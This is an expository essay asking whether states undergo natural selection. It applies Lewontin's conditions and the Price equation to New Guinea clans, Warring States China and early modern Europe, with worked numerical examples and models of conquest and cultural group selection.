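# Can States Undergo Natural Selection? Variation, Inheritance and Differential Reproduction among States

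## The conditions for natural selection and what they would mean for states

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common in a population because members with those traits survive and reproduce more than members without them. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace proposed it in 1858 to explain how organisms change and come to fit their surroundings. Scholars of world politics later applied the idea to states. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave one version in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states live with no government above them and gain or lose from competition depending on how they behave, whatever their leaders intend. On this view, the states that exist today are roughly the ones that competition selected.

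There are only about 200 states, a state may last for centuries, and many years pass in which none splits, merges or disappears. In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Alexander Wendt pointed out that Waltz himself had noticed how seldom states die, which gives selection few chances to operate. Wendt did think selection had mattered in the past. He cited the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, and he took the fall to about 200 as a sign that many of them had failed to reproduce, partly because they were bad at power politics.

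The fall in the number of political units is good evidence that such units used to end often, but weaker evidence of selection. The number would have fallen just as far if villages and chiefdoms had merged with their neighbours at random, and the survivors would have had no particular advantage over the units that disappeared. To distinguish selection from random merger, we need an exact account of what selection requires.

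### Lewontin's three principles

Most discussions start from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Members of a population differ in their form, physiology and behaviour.
2. These differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction, which depend on the environment.
3. Parents that contribute much to later generations tend to have offspring that also contribute much, so that fitness is heritable.

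Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve while all three conditions hold. He held that they apply equally to organisms, molecules, whole populations and species. One of his examples, about as simple as a reproducing thing can be, comes from the biochemist Alexander Oparin's account of the origin of life. In that account, molecules in water gathered into droplets called coacervates, which took in material and grew, but also broke down. Both rates depended on what a droplet contained, so droplets of some compositions grew, divided and replaced the others. Selection could not act on the loose molecules that came before the droplets, because those molecules could not bring about copies of themselves. A state roughly resembles such a droplet, in that it has a boundary, draws in resources, grows and sometimes divides.

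States do not need genes to undergo natural selection. Lewontin required only a correlation between parent and offspring, and he said that cultural inheritance would do. He did not require a struggle either. Two strains of bacteria with surplus food undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Selection among states likewise does not need war. If federations broke up into new states more often than centralised states did, and the new states were also federations, federations would spread even in a world at peace. War is not enough for selection if the winners and losers differ in no lasting trait, or if the winners leave no successors that resemble them.

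States vary in many ways, but selection among them can explain a trait only if they have varied in that trait. Waltz assumed that states are self-regarding before they interact. Wendt objected that selection among states cannot produce a trait that is part of being a state, just as competition among people cannot explain why people have the number of chromosomes they do. Selection can explain why states are self-regarding only if some states were not. The objection applies to everything states have by definition, such as a territory and a government, but not to traits in which they differ, such as how much tax they collect or whether they conscript soldiers.

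Lewontin later revised the third principle, in 1978 and 1980, to require that the trait be heritable rather than fitness. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) used height to show why fitness need not be heritable. If tall people in one generation have more children, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many children people have. Similarly, a form of army that helped states in one century could spread even if it did not help them in the next.

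Inheritance in this sense requires successors to resemble the particular states they came from, or copied, more than they resemble other states. They need not be exact copies, but close resemblance alone is not enough. If every state had the same kind of ministry of finance, a new state's ministry would resemble its parent's no more than any other state's, and selection would have no variation to act on.

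### Why the conditions do not guarantee the result

Godfrey-Smith argues that treating variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction as a guarantee of evolution confuses two uses of the three principles. They can serve as a recipe, which gives conditions sufficient to bring about a change, or as a summary, which describes what all cases of evolution by natural selection have in common once the change has happened. No short formula does both, because a simple recipe misses some genuine cases and a summary that covers them all has little predictive power.

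He gives counterexamples in both directions. In one, members of type A split in two every day and members of type B every two days. Every individual leaves two offspring, so the types are equal by offspring count, but A multiplies by 2 each day and B by only about 1.41. This is selection, even though the recipe's conditions are not met. In another, which he takes from the philosopher Robert Brandon, wealthy individuals have more offspring and wealth is strongly heritable, but offspring tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents. In a worked example with a population of twelve, the two tendencies cancel exactly, so the distribution of wealth stays the same in the next generation even though all the recipe's ingredients are present. Something similar could happen among states if strong states left more successors but each breakaway began weaker than its parent.

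Godfrey-Smith therefore offers two formulations, a recipe and a summary. In the recipe, he assumes that generations do not overlap and says a trait will evolve if it varies, if it covaries with the number of offspring partly because it affects that number, and if offspring inherit it without a systematic shift in one direction. In the summary, he drops the assumption about generations and defines evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to variation among its members that is inherited and causes them to reproduce at different rates.

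The principles of natural selection apply to states better as a summary of past change than as a recipe for predicting change, because the generations of states overlap about as much as generations can. A state as old as France and one as new as South Sudan belong to the same population. An argument that infers the survival of the fittest states directly from competition treats the principles as a recipe, which isn't justified for states. We can still take a change that has already happened, such as the spread of mass armies, and ask whether unequal reproduction caused it.

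Although people may expect otherwise, neither formulation requires variation to be random or the outcome to be complex. The fact that rulers design their institutions deliberately therefore doesn't rule out natural selection among states. A single round of selection can also occur without cumulative adaptation, which is the build-up of complex and useful traits over many rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Natural Selection* gives the example of a light-sensitive patch that could become an eye through a great many rounds of selection, each improving it a little. The distinction matters for states because those that last for centuries go through few rounds. Showing that selection produced the complex institutions of a modern state would take much more than evidence that some states outlasted others.

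The summary does include reproduction. Godfrey-Smith excludes pure culling, where some members die and none reproduce, although he regards the exact border as partly a matter of decision. The record of state deaths since 1816 offers a way to examine how far selection can go through survival alone.

### What counts as a state's offspring

It is usually easy to tell whether an organism has reproduced, but Godfrey-Smith discusses some hard cases in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Many plants send out runners that grow new stems genetically nearly identical to the old plant, and botanists have argued for decades over whether this is reproduction or just growth. Collective entities raise a further doubt, because their parts can multiply without the whole reproducing. For example, a state has not reproduced when its population doubles.

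At least three processes could count as reproduction among states. The most literal is secession, as when Bangladesh separated from Pakistan in 1971. If the new state keeps the courts, laws and army regulations of the old one, this is vertical transmission, the passing of traits from a parent state to one that leaves it. The second is horizontal transmission, in which one existing state copies another. Japan's constitution of 1889 borrowed heavily from Prussia's, and one could call the Japan of 1889 a successor of Prussia in that respect. The third is growth. A state that annexes its neighbour and installs its own governors there becomes larger without producing a new state, much as a plant spreads by runners.

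A state's fitness is the expected number of successors it leaves, counting its own survival, and that number depends on what counts as reproduction. If reproduction is taken literally and only breakaways count, a rich and stable country that has never lost a province has a fitness of about one, the same as a poor and stable one. An empire that breaks up into fifteen republics has a much higher fitness. This is a problem for theories in which the fittest state is the most powerful. If growth counts, the empire does well while it expands and badly when it breaks up.

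Authors disagree most about copying, and part of the disagreement is about what is being selected. Wendt uses the term natural selection only for cases in which a trait spreads or vanishes because of what happens to the states that have it. When states adopt the practices of others they regard as successful, he calls it cultural selection. He stresses that this is much faster, since it can transform a population within one generation, while natural selection would need many. He cites the sociologist John Meyer and his colleagues, who documented that states rapidly became more alike in the late twentieth century even though those that stayed different faced no threat to their survival.

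Lewontin accepted that offspring could get their traits by learning from their parents, but he did not claim that learning from someone makes the learner that person's offspring. A state that copies another already existed, with its own history and institutions. The copying can still be treated as selection, but the natural unit is then the practice. A way of raising taxes reproduces when another treasury adopts it, and states are the environment in which it does well or badly. Practices could undergo intense selection of this kind even if no state ever formed or dissolved. Evidence that the practices states use are selected is therefore not evidence that states themselves are selected.

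Even for practices, descent may be hard to trace. The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that inheritance requires one-way links from ancestors to descendants, and few enough of them to trace. Much human influence does not meet these conditions. When two people revise a theory together, each correcting the other, neither is the parent of the ideas they end up sharing. If a song owes a little to every other song its singer has heard, it has too many parents to trace. The same problems arise when a constitutional convention reads twenty foreign constitutions, or when two rival general staffs spend decades adjusting to each other. In such cases, the number of successors a given state's practice has left may be undefined.

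States consist of people, so selection among states is a form of group selection, in which whole groups succeed or fail. Selection inside the groups can work against it. Lewontin described certain genes in house mice that get into more than their share of successful sperm, but that also kill or sterilise mice carrying two copies and can drive small populations extinct. Selection acts on these genes at the level of the sperm, the mouse and the population at once. Officials who pocket the taxes they collect could be the political equivalent, if they get ahead of honest colleagues within their own state while states full of them lose out to their neighbours.

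### The Price equation

George Price, an American chemist who turned to evolutionary theory late in a restless career, found a way to do the accounts. In *Price's equation made clear* (2020), the biologist Andy Gardner presents the equation as a statement about any two collections of things, provided one can link each member of the later collection to a parent in the earlier one. It divides the change in the average of some trait into two parts:

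Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is a state's value for the trait, for instance the percentage of national income it collects in taxes. A bar marks an average, so Δz̄ is the average among the successors minus the average among the original states. The number of successors a state actually leaves, including itself if it survives, is w, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if high-tax states tend to leave more successors, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is neither tendency. Δz is the average value of a state's successors minus the state's own value. E is an average over the original states, and because Δz is multiplied by w, states with many successors count for more.

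Take four states:

| State | Tax share (z) | Successors (w) | Tax share of each successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| B | 20 | 1 | 25 |
| C | 30 | 1 | 35 |
| D | 40 | 2 | 45 |

A, B, C and D all survive, and D also gives rise to a breakaway state. Every successor, including the surviving states in their later form, collects 5 points more than its parent did. The average rises by 8 points, from 25 to 33 among the five successors.

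For the covariance part, the average of w times z is (10 + 20 + 30 + 80) / 4 = 35. The average of w is 1.25 and the average of z is 25, and their product is 31.25. The covariance is therefore 35 − 31.25 = 3.75, and dividing by 1.25 gives 3. For the part due to change within lineages, the average of w times Δz is (5 + 5 + 5 + 10) / 4 = 6.25, and dividing by 1.25 gives 5. So of the rise of 8 points, 3 came from D leaving more successors and 5 from change within lineages. The 3 can also be checked without the formula, because if no state had raised taxes, the average would still have gone from 25 to 28, with two states at 40 instead of one.

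Biologists call the covariance part selection and the rest transmission. Deliberate reform belongs to transmission. If each of the four parliaments voted for higher taxes, the 5 points are due to those votes, even if the states competed fiercely. In genetics, transmission is usually close to zero because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations are undirected. Nettle argues that we can almost never assume this for human culture, since people change what they learn in consistent directions and often on purpose.

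He illustrates the danger with a simulation of 1,000 singers over twenty generations, in which songs become steadily simpler. In one run, selection favors simple songs because their singers attract more learners. In another, there is no selection because learners pick their teachers at random, but songs become simpler because learners forget some of the details. In the last, selection favors complicated songs because their singers attract more learners, but the learners forget so much that songs become simpler anyway. The three graphs look almost the same. A graph of rising taxes or growing armies across several centuries could likewise reflect selection for strong states, no selection, or reform that overcame selection against them.

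The same change can also be correctly classed as selection or as change within a lineage, depending on what counts as an offspring in the equation. In a second example, A, B, C and D again start at 10, 20, 30 and 40. No state splits or dies, and the only reform is that A replaces its tax system with D's. The average rises from 25 to 32.5. If the units are states, each has left one successor, so the covariance is zero and the whole 7.5 is change within A's lineage. If the units are tax systems, D's has left two successors and A's none, and every successor matches its parent exactly, so the whole 7.5 is selection.

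Growth can also count towards selection, because Gardner lets the members of a population carry different weights, for example when some are physically larger. Suppose the four states are equal in size and D, instead of being copied, conquers A and taxes it at 40. If states are weighted by territory, the average again rises by 7.5, and all of the rise is due to selection. If each state counts once, the three that remain have an average of 30, so the rise is 5, and it comes entirely from A's death. Anyone who reports that states have or have not undergone selection has chosen one of these ways of counting and should say which.

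### Selection and luck

The equation defines the two parts of a change, but predicting the change requires other models. Some critics find the equation empty because it is true of any set of numbers. They compare it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child who is new to football needs to be told exactly this. The equation also does not identify causes. Samir Okasha and Jun Otsuka argue in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that the two parts correspond to causal processes only if one adds substantive assumptions about what causes what.

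For states, the missing assumption is often about luck. D left two successors, but perhaps all four states were equally likely to split. If so, all four had the same fitness, an expected 1.25 successors each, and the 3 points in the covariance part are drift, which is change caused by chance differences in survival and reproduction. If A had split instead, that part would have been minus 3. (Gardner and Nettle both use "fitness" for w itself, and Gardner switches to the expected number to remove the effects of chance.) Such accidents mostly cancel out in a large population but not among four states, and *Historical Contingencies in the Evolution of States and Their Militaries* (2018) argues that war leaves the international system more open to chance than other areas of policy are.

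One can write the separation into the equation by splitting w into its expected value and the deviation from it, then taking the covariance of each with the trait. This requires knowing the expected value, and nobody can rerun the twentieth century to see how often Poland survives. Godfrey-Smith's deeper objection is that an outcome may match the expected value by accident, so the match does not show what produced it. He prefers to ask whether differences in the trait helped cause the differences in reproduction. Asking this also identifies hitchhiking, where a useless trait spreads because it happens to accompany a useful one. If island states last longer because of the sea, and most of them have parliaments, parliaments will become more common even though they did not help those states survive.

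It is harder to say whether an island state that lasts because of the sea around it is a case of selection or drift. Pierrick Bourrat's *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection Without Perfect Inheritance?* (2019) explains that Godfrey-Smith later proposed that selection works through a thing's intrinsic properties, such as its chemical composition, and drift through extrinsic ones, such as its location. By that standard, the island state's long life is drift. Bourrat thinks the test needs tightening, because an intrinsic property can itself result from luck. He imagines two organisms equally susceptible to a disease, of which one happens to catch it, burns up its fat fighting it and leaves fewer offspring. Its lack of fat is intrinsic but is still a product of bad luck. Similarly, a state may fall because its treasury is empty, and the treasury may be empty only because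 the plague reached its ports and missed its rival's.

Changing conditions raise a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a population in which one type leaves 6 offspring in warm years and 4 in cold years, while the other leaves 4 in warm years and 6 in cold years. A user of the Price equation may treat the weather as part of expected fitness and call the yearly swings selection, or treat it as unforeseeable and call them drift. Standard models of population genetics give each type a fitness for each year, so they class the swings as selection. If one century favours large conscript armies and the next favours small professional ones, a historian who studies each century separately will find strong selection in both, while one who studies them together may find that the two kinds of army did about equally well.

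The question about states can still be answered, but not just by counting the states that died and those that survived. The same questions apply to New Guinea clans, the kingdoms of ancient China and the present members of the United Nations: how many units there are and how they differ, what they pass on and to whom, which of them leave more successors, and whether the trait in question is the reason.

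## New Guinea clans that split, die out and are replaced

Clans in the highlands of New Guinea come much closer than present-day states to meeting the conditions for natural selection, because they are numerous, often disappear and sometimes divide. Those of the Mae Enga, who grow sweet potatoes and raise pigs, are among the best documented. The Australian anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt began fieldwork among them in 1955, when the colonial authorities had largely stopped the fighting, but he was mainly interested in the wars fought before Europeans arrived. According to Peter Turchin's summary of Meggitt's findings in *counterproductive way of war*, the Mae Enga numbered about 30,000 and belonged to tribes of seven or eight clans each. A clan was an independent political unit of 300 to 400 people on two to five square kilometres of land, which implies 75 to 100 clans.

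Most wars were between clans, and Meggitt estimated that 35 percent of men died in them. He could determine the outcome of 34 wars. In six, the losers had to leave their land altogether. In 19, the winners took some land, and the other nine ended in stalemate.

### How often clans disappeared

The main attempt to measure how fast such groups die out is *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* by Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995). They used ethnographers' reports of violent conflicts among highland clans, including Meggitt's. In *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) explain that extinction in these cases is social rather than physical, meaning that the clan stops existing as a group but most of its members survive.

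By this measure, the Mae Enga lost 18 percent of their clans in a generation of 25 years. At that rate, fewer than half of the clans would survive a century. Turchin reports rates of 1.6 to 31.3 percent for other New Guinea peoples, with a median of 16.7 percent, so the Mae Enga were not unusual. However, *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* (Zhang and Mace, 2021) cites the same study for a rate of 10 percent. Selection could not work as quickly at that lower rate.

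Suppose a custom completely protects clans from dying out, and the surviving clans refill the empty land in proportion to their numbers. If a fraction e of the clans without the custom die out each generation, the ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) per generation. The table shows how long the custom would take to spread from 1 percent of clans to 99 percent.

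| Clans without the custom that die per 25 years | Years to spread from 1% to 99% of clans |
|---|---|
| 1.6% | 14,000 |
| 10% | 2,200 |
| 16.7% | 1,300 |
| 18% | 1,200 |
| 31.3% | 600 |

These times are short for genetic evolution but long for political history. They are also underestimates, because they assume that a custom protects a clan completely, and no real custom does. A custom that only halved the risk of extinction would take nearly twice as long to spread. It might also never start spreading, because a custom that begins in one clan can disappear with that clan.

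### How one clan replaces another

A clan usually died out after a neighbour defeated it. The attackers tried to surprise and rout the whole clan so they could occupy its territory, and they destroyed houses, crops, pigs and ceremonial grounds to demoralise the defenders. If the defence collapsed, the losers fled to relatives or friends in other clans, which took them in. The old clan had then lost its land, and its members no longer acted together.

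If the Mae Enga had lost 18 percent of their clans every generation without forming new ones, nine tenths of the clans would have disappeared in less than 300 years. Dozens still existed in 1955, so either the losses had usually been lower or new clans had kept forming. Meggitt's evidence includes clans that split, sometimes after a killing. But the winners of a war did not always split. Many just held more land, so they grew without reproducing. A winning clan reproduced only when some of its people became a separate clan, whether on the land it had taken or elsewhere.

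Where the settlers come from also matters. In *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2010) assume in one model that people from a single surviving group resettle vacant land, and they cite the New Guinea study among their evidence for this. Settlers from one clan bring that clan's customs, so the new clan has an identifiable parent and resembles it. If settlers came from ten clans, the new clan would start out close to the average of all ten, and each resettlement would make the clans more alike.

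The New Guinea reports contain deaths, births and a plausible form of inheritance. Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that the reports contain much less about which customs helped a clan survive, so they turn to the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly traced the success of the Nuer to their rules about bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's. These rules helped hold together larger tribes, which could send more men to fight. The Nuer expanded rapidly at the expense of the Dinka in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and absorbed many of them. Unlike the New Guinea cases, this one has a lasting difference between the groups and an account of how it affected the outcome.

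### Why refugees need not erase the differences between groups

Refugees can undermine selection among groups if they bring whatever made them lose into the winning clans. This is a serious problem for selection on genes, because refugees keep their genes and pass them to their children. A few generations of flight and intermarriage would leave neighbouring clans genetically much alike. Refugees can give up their customs, however, and have good reason to if their hosts punish those who don't conform.

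Boyd and colleagues show how this works in a model with two practices, 0 and 1. Let x be the share of a group that follows practice 1. The payoffs to people who follow each practice are:

w₀ = 1 + gx

w₁ = 1 + s(x − x̃) + gx

The term gx is a benefit that practice 1 brings to everyone in the group, including those who don't follow it. The term s(x − x̃) is the private gain or loss from following practice 1. It is positive when x is above the threshold x̃ and negative when x is below it, so each practice has the higher payoff where it is common. Each person then compares payoffs with someone else, usually from the same group, and adopts that person's practice with probability ½[1 + β(difference in payoffs)], where the difference is the other person's payoff minus one's own and β measures how strongly people respond to it.

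Suppose s is 0.2, x̃ is 0.5 and β is 1, and refugees who follow practice 1 make up 5 percent of a clan. Their payoff is 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09 lower than their hosts'. A refugee who meets a host therefore has a 54.5 percent chance of switching practices, while a host who meets a refugee has a 45.5 percent chance. The two kinds of meeting are equally common, so the refugees' practice becomes rarer unless enough newcomers keep arriving.

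The outcome depends on how strong this pressure is compared with mixing between groups. Boyd and colleagues simulated 500 groups of 100 people in which 2 percent of comparisons were with outsiders. At the start, half the groups followed one practice and half the other, so all the variation was between groups. When people responded weakly to payoffs, the share of variation between groups soon fell to about 20 percent. When the response was 50 times as strong, it settled at about 80 percent.

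They then added extinction in a simulation of 50 groups of 1,000 people. One group began with a practice that protected it from extinction, and the practice spread over 500 simulated years as other groups died out and settlers from surviving groups replaced them. Boyd and colleagues describe the extinction rates as roughly consistent with those in tribal societies. But a group entirely without the practice had a 1.5 percent chance of dying out each year, or about 31 percent over 25 years, which is the highest rate reported from New Guinea. At the median rate, the practice would have spread about half as fast.

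In these models, a beneficial practice can also spread from group to group by copying, without any group dying or reproducing. If people copy only their near neighbours, one successful group can tip the next past the threshold, and that group can then tip the one after it.

### The dispute over the models

The biologists Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman, with several colleagues, challenged this account in papers from 2007 and 2008. In their models, learning from peers could make altruism harder to evolve than if people inherited it from their parents, as they do genes. One reason is that they assumed people respond weakly to payoffs compared with the rate of mixing. Groups then differ mainly because their members happen to have learned from the same few people, and this source of variation shrinks as groups grow. By their approximation, with 2 percent mixing, about 25 percent of the variation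 is between groups when groups have 100 people, but only about 7 percent when they have 350, the size of a Mae Enga clan.

Lehmann and Feldman also found that conformism, the tendency to copy the majority, made altruism less likely to spread when it starts out rare. In their model, people form new groups at random every generation, so a group that happens to contain many altruists breaks up before it can outlast the others. Boyd and colleagues accept the mathematics of both results but reply that real groups stay together and that people adjust quickly to local norms. One of their examples is the border between Romance and Germanic languages in Europe, which still lies roughly where the Roman advance stopped 2,000 years ago, although large numbers of people have crossed it. If newcomers and their children had not adopted the local language, the border would have blurred long ago.

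They also tested whether a few influential teachers could account for such differences. In a Fijian village of 210 people, Henrich and a colleague asked residents whom they would consult about fishing, yams and medicinal plants. Residents named some people much more often than others, but the chance that two villagers would have learned from the same person was only about 3 to 5 percent. That chance is too low to explain why millions of people share a language and many norms.

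The reply is convincing for large peoples with different languages but weaker for clans. Boyd and colleagues allow that differences among bands or villages within one people could be due to chance in who learns from whom, as in the rival models. But the extinction rates come from clans, which are also small groups within one people. The argument therefore combines the high extinction rate of small groups with the lasting differences of large ones, while selection is strong only if groups at the same level have both.

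Geography poses a separate difficulty. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (2021) notes that a cancellation effect among groups makes costly cooperation harder, though not impossible, to evolve. The effect arises when groups compete mainly with their neighbours. If a cooperative clan splits and its daughter clans settle nearby, its closest rivals will soon be other cooperative clans, which are harder to beat.

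### Turchin's puzzle

Turchin argues that war was the main force behind the growth of large states. When he presented this theory, people often objected that New Guinea had constant war but no states. Farming there is almost as old as in the Fertile Crescent, so if competition among groups produces states, the highlands should have had them long ago.

Turchin answers that the clans were too similar. Winners and losers spoke the same dialect, fought with the same weapons, grew the same crops and followed the same rules of social behaviour, so no custom became more or less common when one clan replaced another. He calls the selection on clans very strong, but deaths among identical clans are not selection, because the covariance in the Price equation is then zero.

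The clans must have differed in ways that may well have decided wars, such as their numbers and allies. But these differences would have had little lasting effect unless new clans inherited them. Even if size helps clans win wars, a large clan that splits does not pass on its size, because it produces two smaller clans.

The other part of Turchin's answer is that clans died out often, tribes less often, and language groups very rarely. Customs differed most between language groups, but mountains and forest protected these groups from one another. He contrasts New Guinea with the Eurasian steppe, where Iranian, Turkic and Mongolic speakers spread in turn across thousands of kilometres of open grassland. He cites New Guinea's more than 1,000 languages as evidence that its language groups seldom died out. But a region could also have many languages because isolated valleys keep producing new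 ones, so the number alone does not show that few died out.

Turchin later tested the wider theory with Thomas Currie and others on 3,000 years of history in Africa, Europe and Asia. They found that large societies were more common where farming was older and the steppe was nearer. They used distance from the steppe as a stand-in for the intensity of war, but it could also reflect trade or the spread of horses. Doug Jones, commenting on Turchin's essay, offered explanations of the New Guinea case that do not rely on selection. Most regions formed their first state under the influence of a neighbouring one, and New Guinea may have had no such neighbour. Root crops may also be harder to tax than grain, which farmers must harvest and store where collectors can find it.

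Even if the clans had varied more, their wars might not have produced a state. A state combines many institutions, such as a way of collecting taxes, officials who pass the taxes on and a ruler whom distant villages obey. By the calculation above, one custom would take about 1,300 years to spread through the clans at the median extinction rate. If ten customs had to spread one after another, each building on the last, they would take about 13,000 years, which is longer than anyone has farmed in New Guinea. Several customs could spread at once, but only if each was useful without the others. War may also have favoured customs that make a state harder to form, such as loyalty to one's clan, which helps a clan defeat its neighbours but makes it harder for clans to unite under one government.

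### How states differ from the clans

Present-day states have the variation that the Mae Enga clans lacked. Boyd and colleagues cite a comparison of neighbouring nations in which differences between nations made up a share of cultural variation at least ten times as large as their share of genetic variation. States also have written laws and schools, which can preserve differences for generations.

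States are replaced more slowly than the clans were and vary more in size. Mae Enga clans had a few hundred members each, so a clan that split could produce two ordinary clans, and most clans could threaten their neighbours, whereas China has more than 100,000 times as many people as Tuvalu. States also seldom die in the way clans did. When one state conquers another, most of the inhabitants usually stay and keep much of their language, law and local administration, which the conqueror has to change if its own institutions are to spread. If the world's 200 or so states died out at the Mae Enga rate, 36 would disappear every 25 years, and settlers from the survivors would have to found 36 new ones to keep the number steady.

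## Elimination by conquest in ancient China and early modern Europe

Most discussions of selection among states cite two periods in which the number of states fell sharply. China's Warring States period began in about 475 BC and ended in 221 BC, when the state of Qin conquered its last rival. In Europe, hundreds of principalities, bishoprics and free cities existed around 1500, and nearly all of them had lost their independence by the First World War. In New Guinea, by contrast, new clans replaced those that lost wars and disappeared.

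On the blog The Scholar's Stage, T. Greer argues that war selected for the strong governments that emerged from these periods rather than causing them. He points out that rulers often reformed their administrations in peacetime, for economic or legal reasons. In his view, states with strong governments then outlasted the others, much as white hares outlast brown ones in the snow. But white hares also have white young, whereas a state that conquers its neighbours usually grows larger without producing new states.

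### How many states disappeared

Historians usually count seven major states in the later Warring States period, and Qin conquered the other six between 230 and 221 BC. The number at the start of the period is less certain because it depends on whether small states are counted. A commenter at The Scholar's Stage puts it at twelve, but there were also minor states, such as Lu and Song, that larger ones absorbed.

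The most quoted figures for Europe come from the American sociologist Charles Tilly. According to First Things' *State-formation*, his work of the 1970s gives 500 independent political units in 1500 and twenty-something four centuries later. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) cites his later estimate of 200 in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918. The starting figure varies because many territories were only partly independent. A free city might collect its own taxes and hire its own troops while still acknowledging the Holy Roman Emperor's authority.

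In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, Abramson (2016) counted a territory as a state if it could tax and no foreign power occupied it, and he treated territories with a common executive as one state. Lübeck therefore counts from 1226, when it gained the right to collect taxes and tolls. In his data, the number of European states fell from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790, a drop of 18 percent in 300 years. The Mae Enga lost the same share of their clans in a single generation, although the European figure understates the losses because new states offset some of them. If Tilly's 25 is roughly right for 1918, about four fifths of the decline came after 1790, in the period of Napoleon and of German and Italian unification, long after cannon and professional infantry had begun to transform war.

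### Conquest, imitation and exit

Forms of government varied across Europe in 1500. Spruyt (2007), in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, describes those that competed to replace feudal rule. Some were city-states, such as Florence. Others were leagues of cities, such as the Hansa, whose member towns traded and sometimes fought together in northern Europe. Others were sovereign territorial states, such as France, where a ruler claimed sole authority inside fixed borders. The forms overlapped, and many northern cities belonged to a league while owing allegiance to a local lord.

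The leagues could be formidable, but they were hard to command. Abramson describes the Swabian League of south German cities, which raised more than 12,000 infantry in 1385. Three years later it lost to a smaller army at Döffingen, partly because some forty commissioners from the member cities had to consent to its manoeuvres. The Hansa had great difficulty taxing its members, and its harshest penalty for a town that refused to pay was expulsion.

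Territorial states eventually displaced both city-states and leagues. The explanation closest to natural selection is that states with strong central governments defeated and annexed the others. Spruyt doubts that conquest was harsh enough to leave only one type of state. He writes that even in biology, selection that strict is rare, and less efficient designs often survive in niches.

Imitation can produce the same result even if no state loses a war. Governments tend to deal with governments of their own kind, and the founders of a new state model it on existing ones so that others will accept it as legitimate. Such copying can be selection among practices, but not among states.

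People can also take their business to the ruler who serves them best, which political scientists call exit. Merchants wanted standard weights and coins, clear property rights and written law. A king who supplied these could collect more in taxes, and one who did not might lose merchants to a neighbour. This would make his state poorer and perhaps smaller, which counts as selection only if states are weighted by wealth or population. Spruyt also stresses that rulers understood the danger and redesigned their governments to meet it, which is deliberate choice.

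People can exit a state only if there is another to go to. Dincecco and Wang (2017), in *Violent Conflict and Political Development over the Long Run*, calculate that Europe had an average of nearly 85 states between 1000 and 1799, while China had 1.5. Before Qin's victory, people in China moved between states. Shang Yang, the minister who reorganised Qin's army and taxes in the fourth century BC, had earlier worked in the rival state of Wei and drew on its reforms. Qin thus owed some of its strength to exit and imitation, but its conquests then eliminated the rival states that people could flee to or copy.

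*Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System* (Acharya and Lee, 2018) models rulers as recognising one another's borders to stop competing for subjects, much as firms in a cartel stop competing for customers, and so keep tax revenues high. If the model is right, territorial states spread partly by agreement among rulers, because such states made exit harder for subjects. Their spread is therefore weak evidence of selection by conquest until we know how much conquest and agreement each contributed.

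### A model in which societies fight over land

In *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, Levine and Modica (2013) model the effects of conquest alone. They define a society as a set of institutions and the way people behave under them, with no fixed population or ruling family. Its strength in a conflict depends on how much military power it produces on each piece of land and how many pieces it holds.

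In the simplest version, two societies divide a fixed number of equal pieces. At most one piece changes hands in each period, and the chance that a society loses one depends on this ratio:

F = (A₀ + own land × own power per piece) / (A₀ + rival's land × rival's power per piece)

A₀ is the strength of outsiders who interfere from behind a barrier such as a sea. It appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so a large A₀ moves the ratio towards 1. If F is at or below a threshold T, the society loses a piece with probability p. Above T, the probability falls to p × ε^(F − T), where ε is a number between 0 and 1.

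Suppose there are ten pieces of land, A₀ is 1, T is 8 and ε is 0.5, so each point of F above T halves the risk of losing a piece. The stronger society produces 1.5 units of power per piece and the weaker one produces 1. If the stronger society holds everything, F is (1 + 15) / 1 = 16 and its risk is 1/256 of p. If the weaker society holds everything, F is 11 and its risk is 1/8 of p. The table shows how the land is divided in the long run.

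| Strength of outsiders (A₀) | Stronger society holds everything | Weaker society holds everything | Both hold land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% of the time | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 9% | 79% |
| 3 | 9% | 9% | 82% |

When outsiders are weak, a rebellion against a society that holds everything starts with almost no strength, so it needs a long run of luck to succeed. The result is hegemony, usually by the more powerful society. When outsiders are strong enough, no society is safe, and the stronger one has no advantage.

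In this version of Levine and Modica's model, greater power makes a society's hegemony last longer but doesn't help the society achieve it. They assume that even a society with nine of the ten pieces of land is below the threshold, so while both societies hold land, each is equally likely to gain the next piece. If they start with five each, they are equally likely to be the first to take everything.

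Their general version allows many societies and reaches a similar conclusion. When outsiders are weak and ε is very small, the societies that hold everything nearly all the time are those whose stable institutions produce the most power. People would live better under other institutions, because officials build up power to collect taxes, and the most powerful states tax too heavily. Levine and Modica contrast this with earlier work in which people migrate freely and efficient institutions win.

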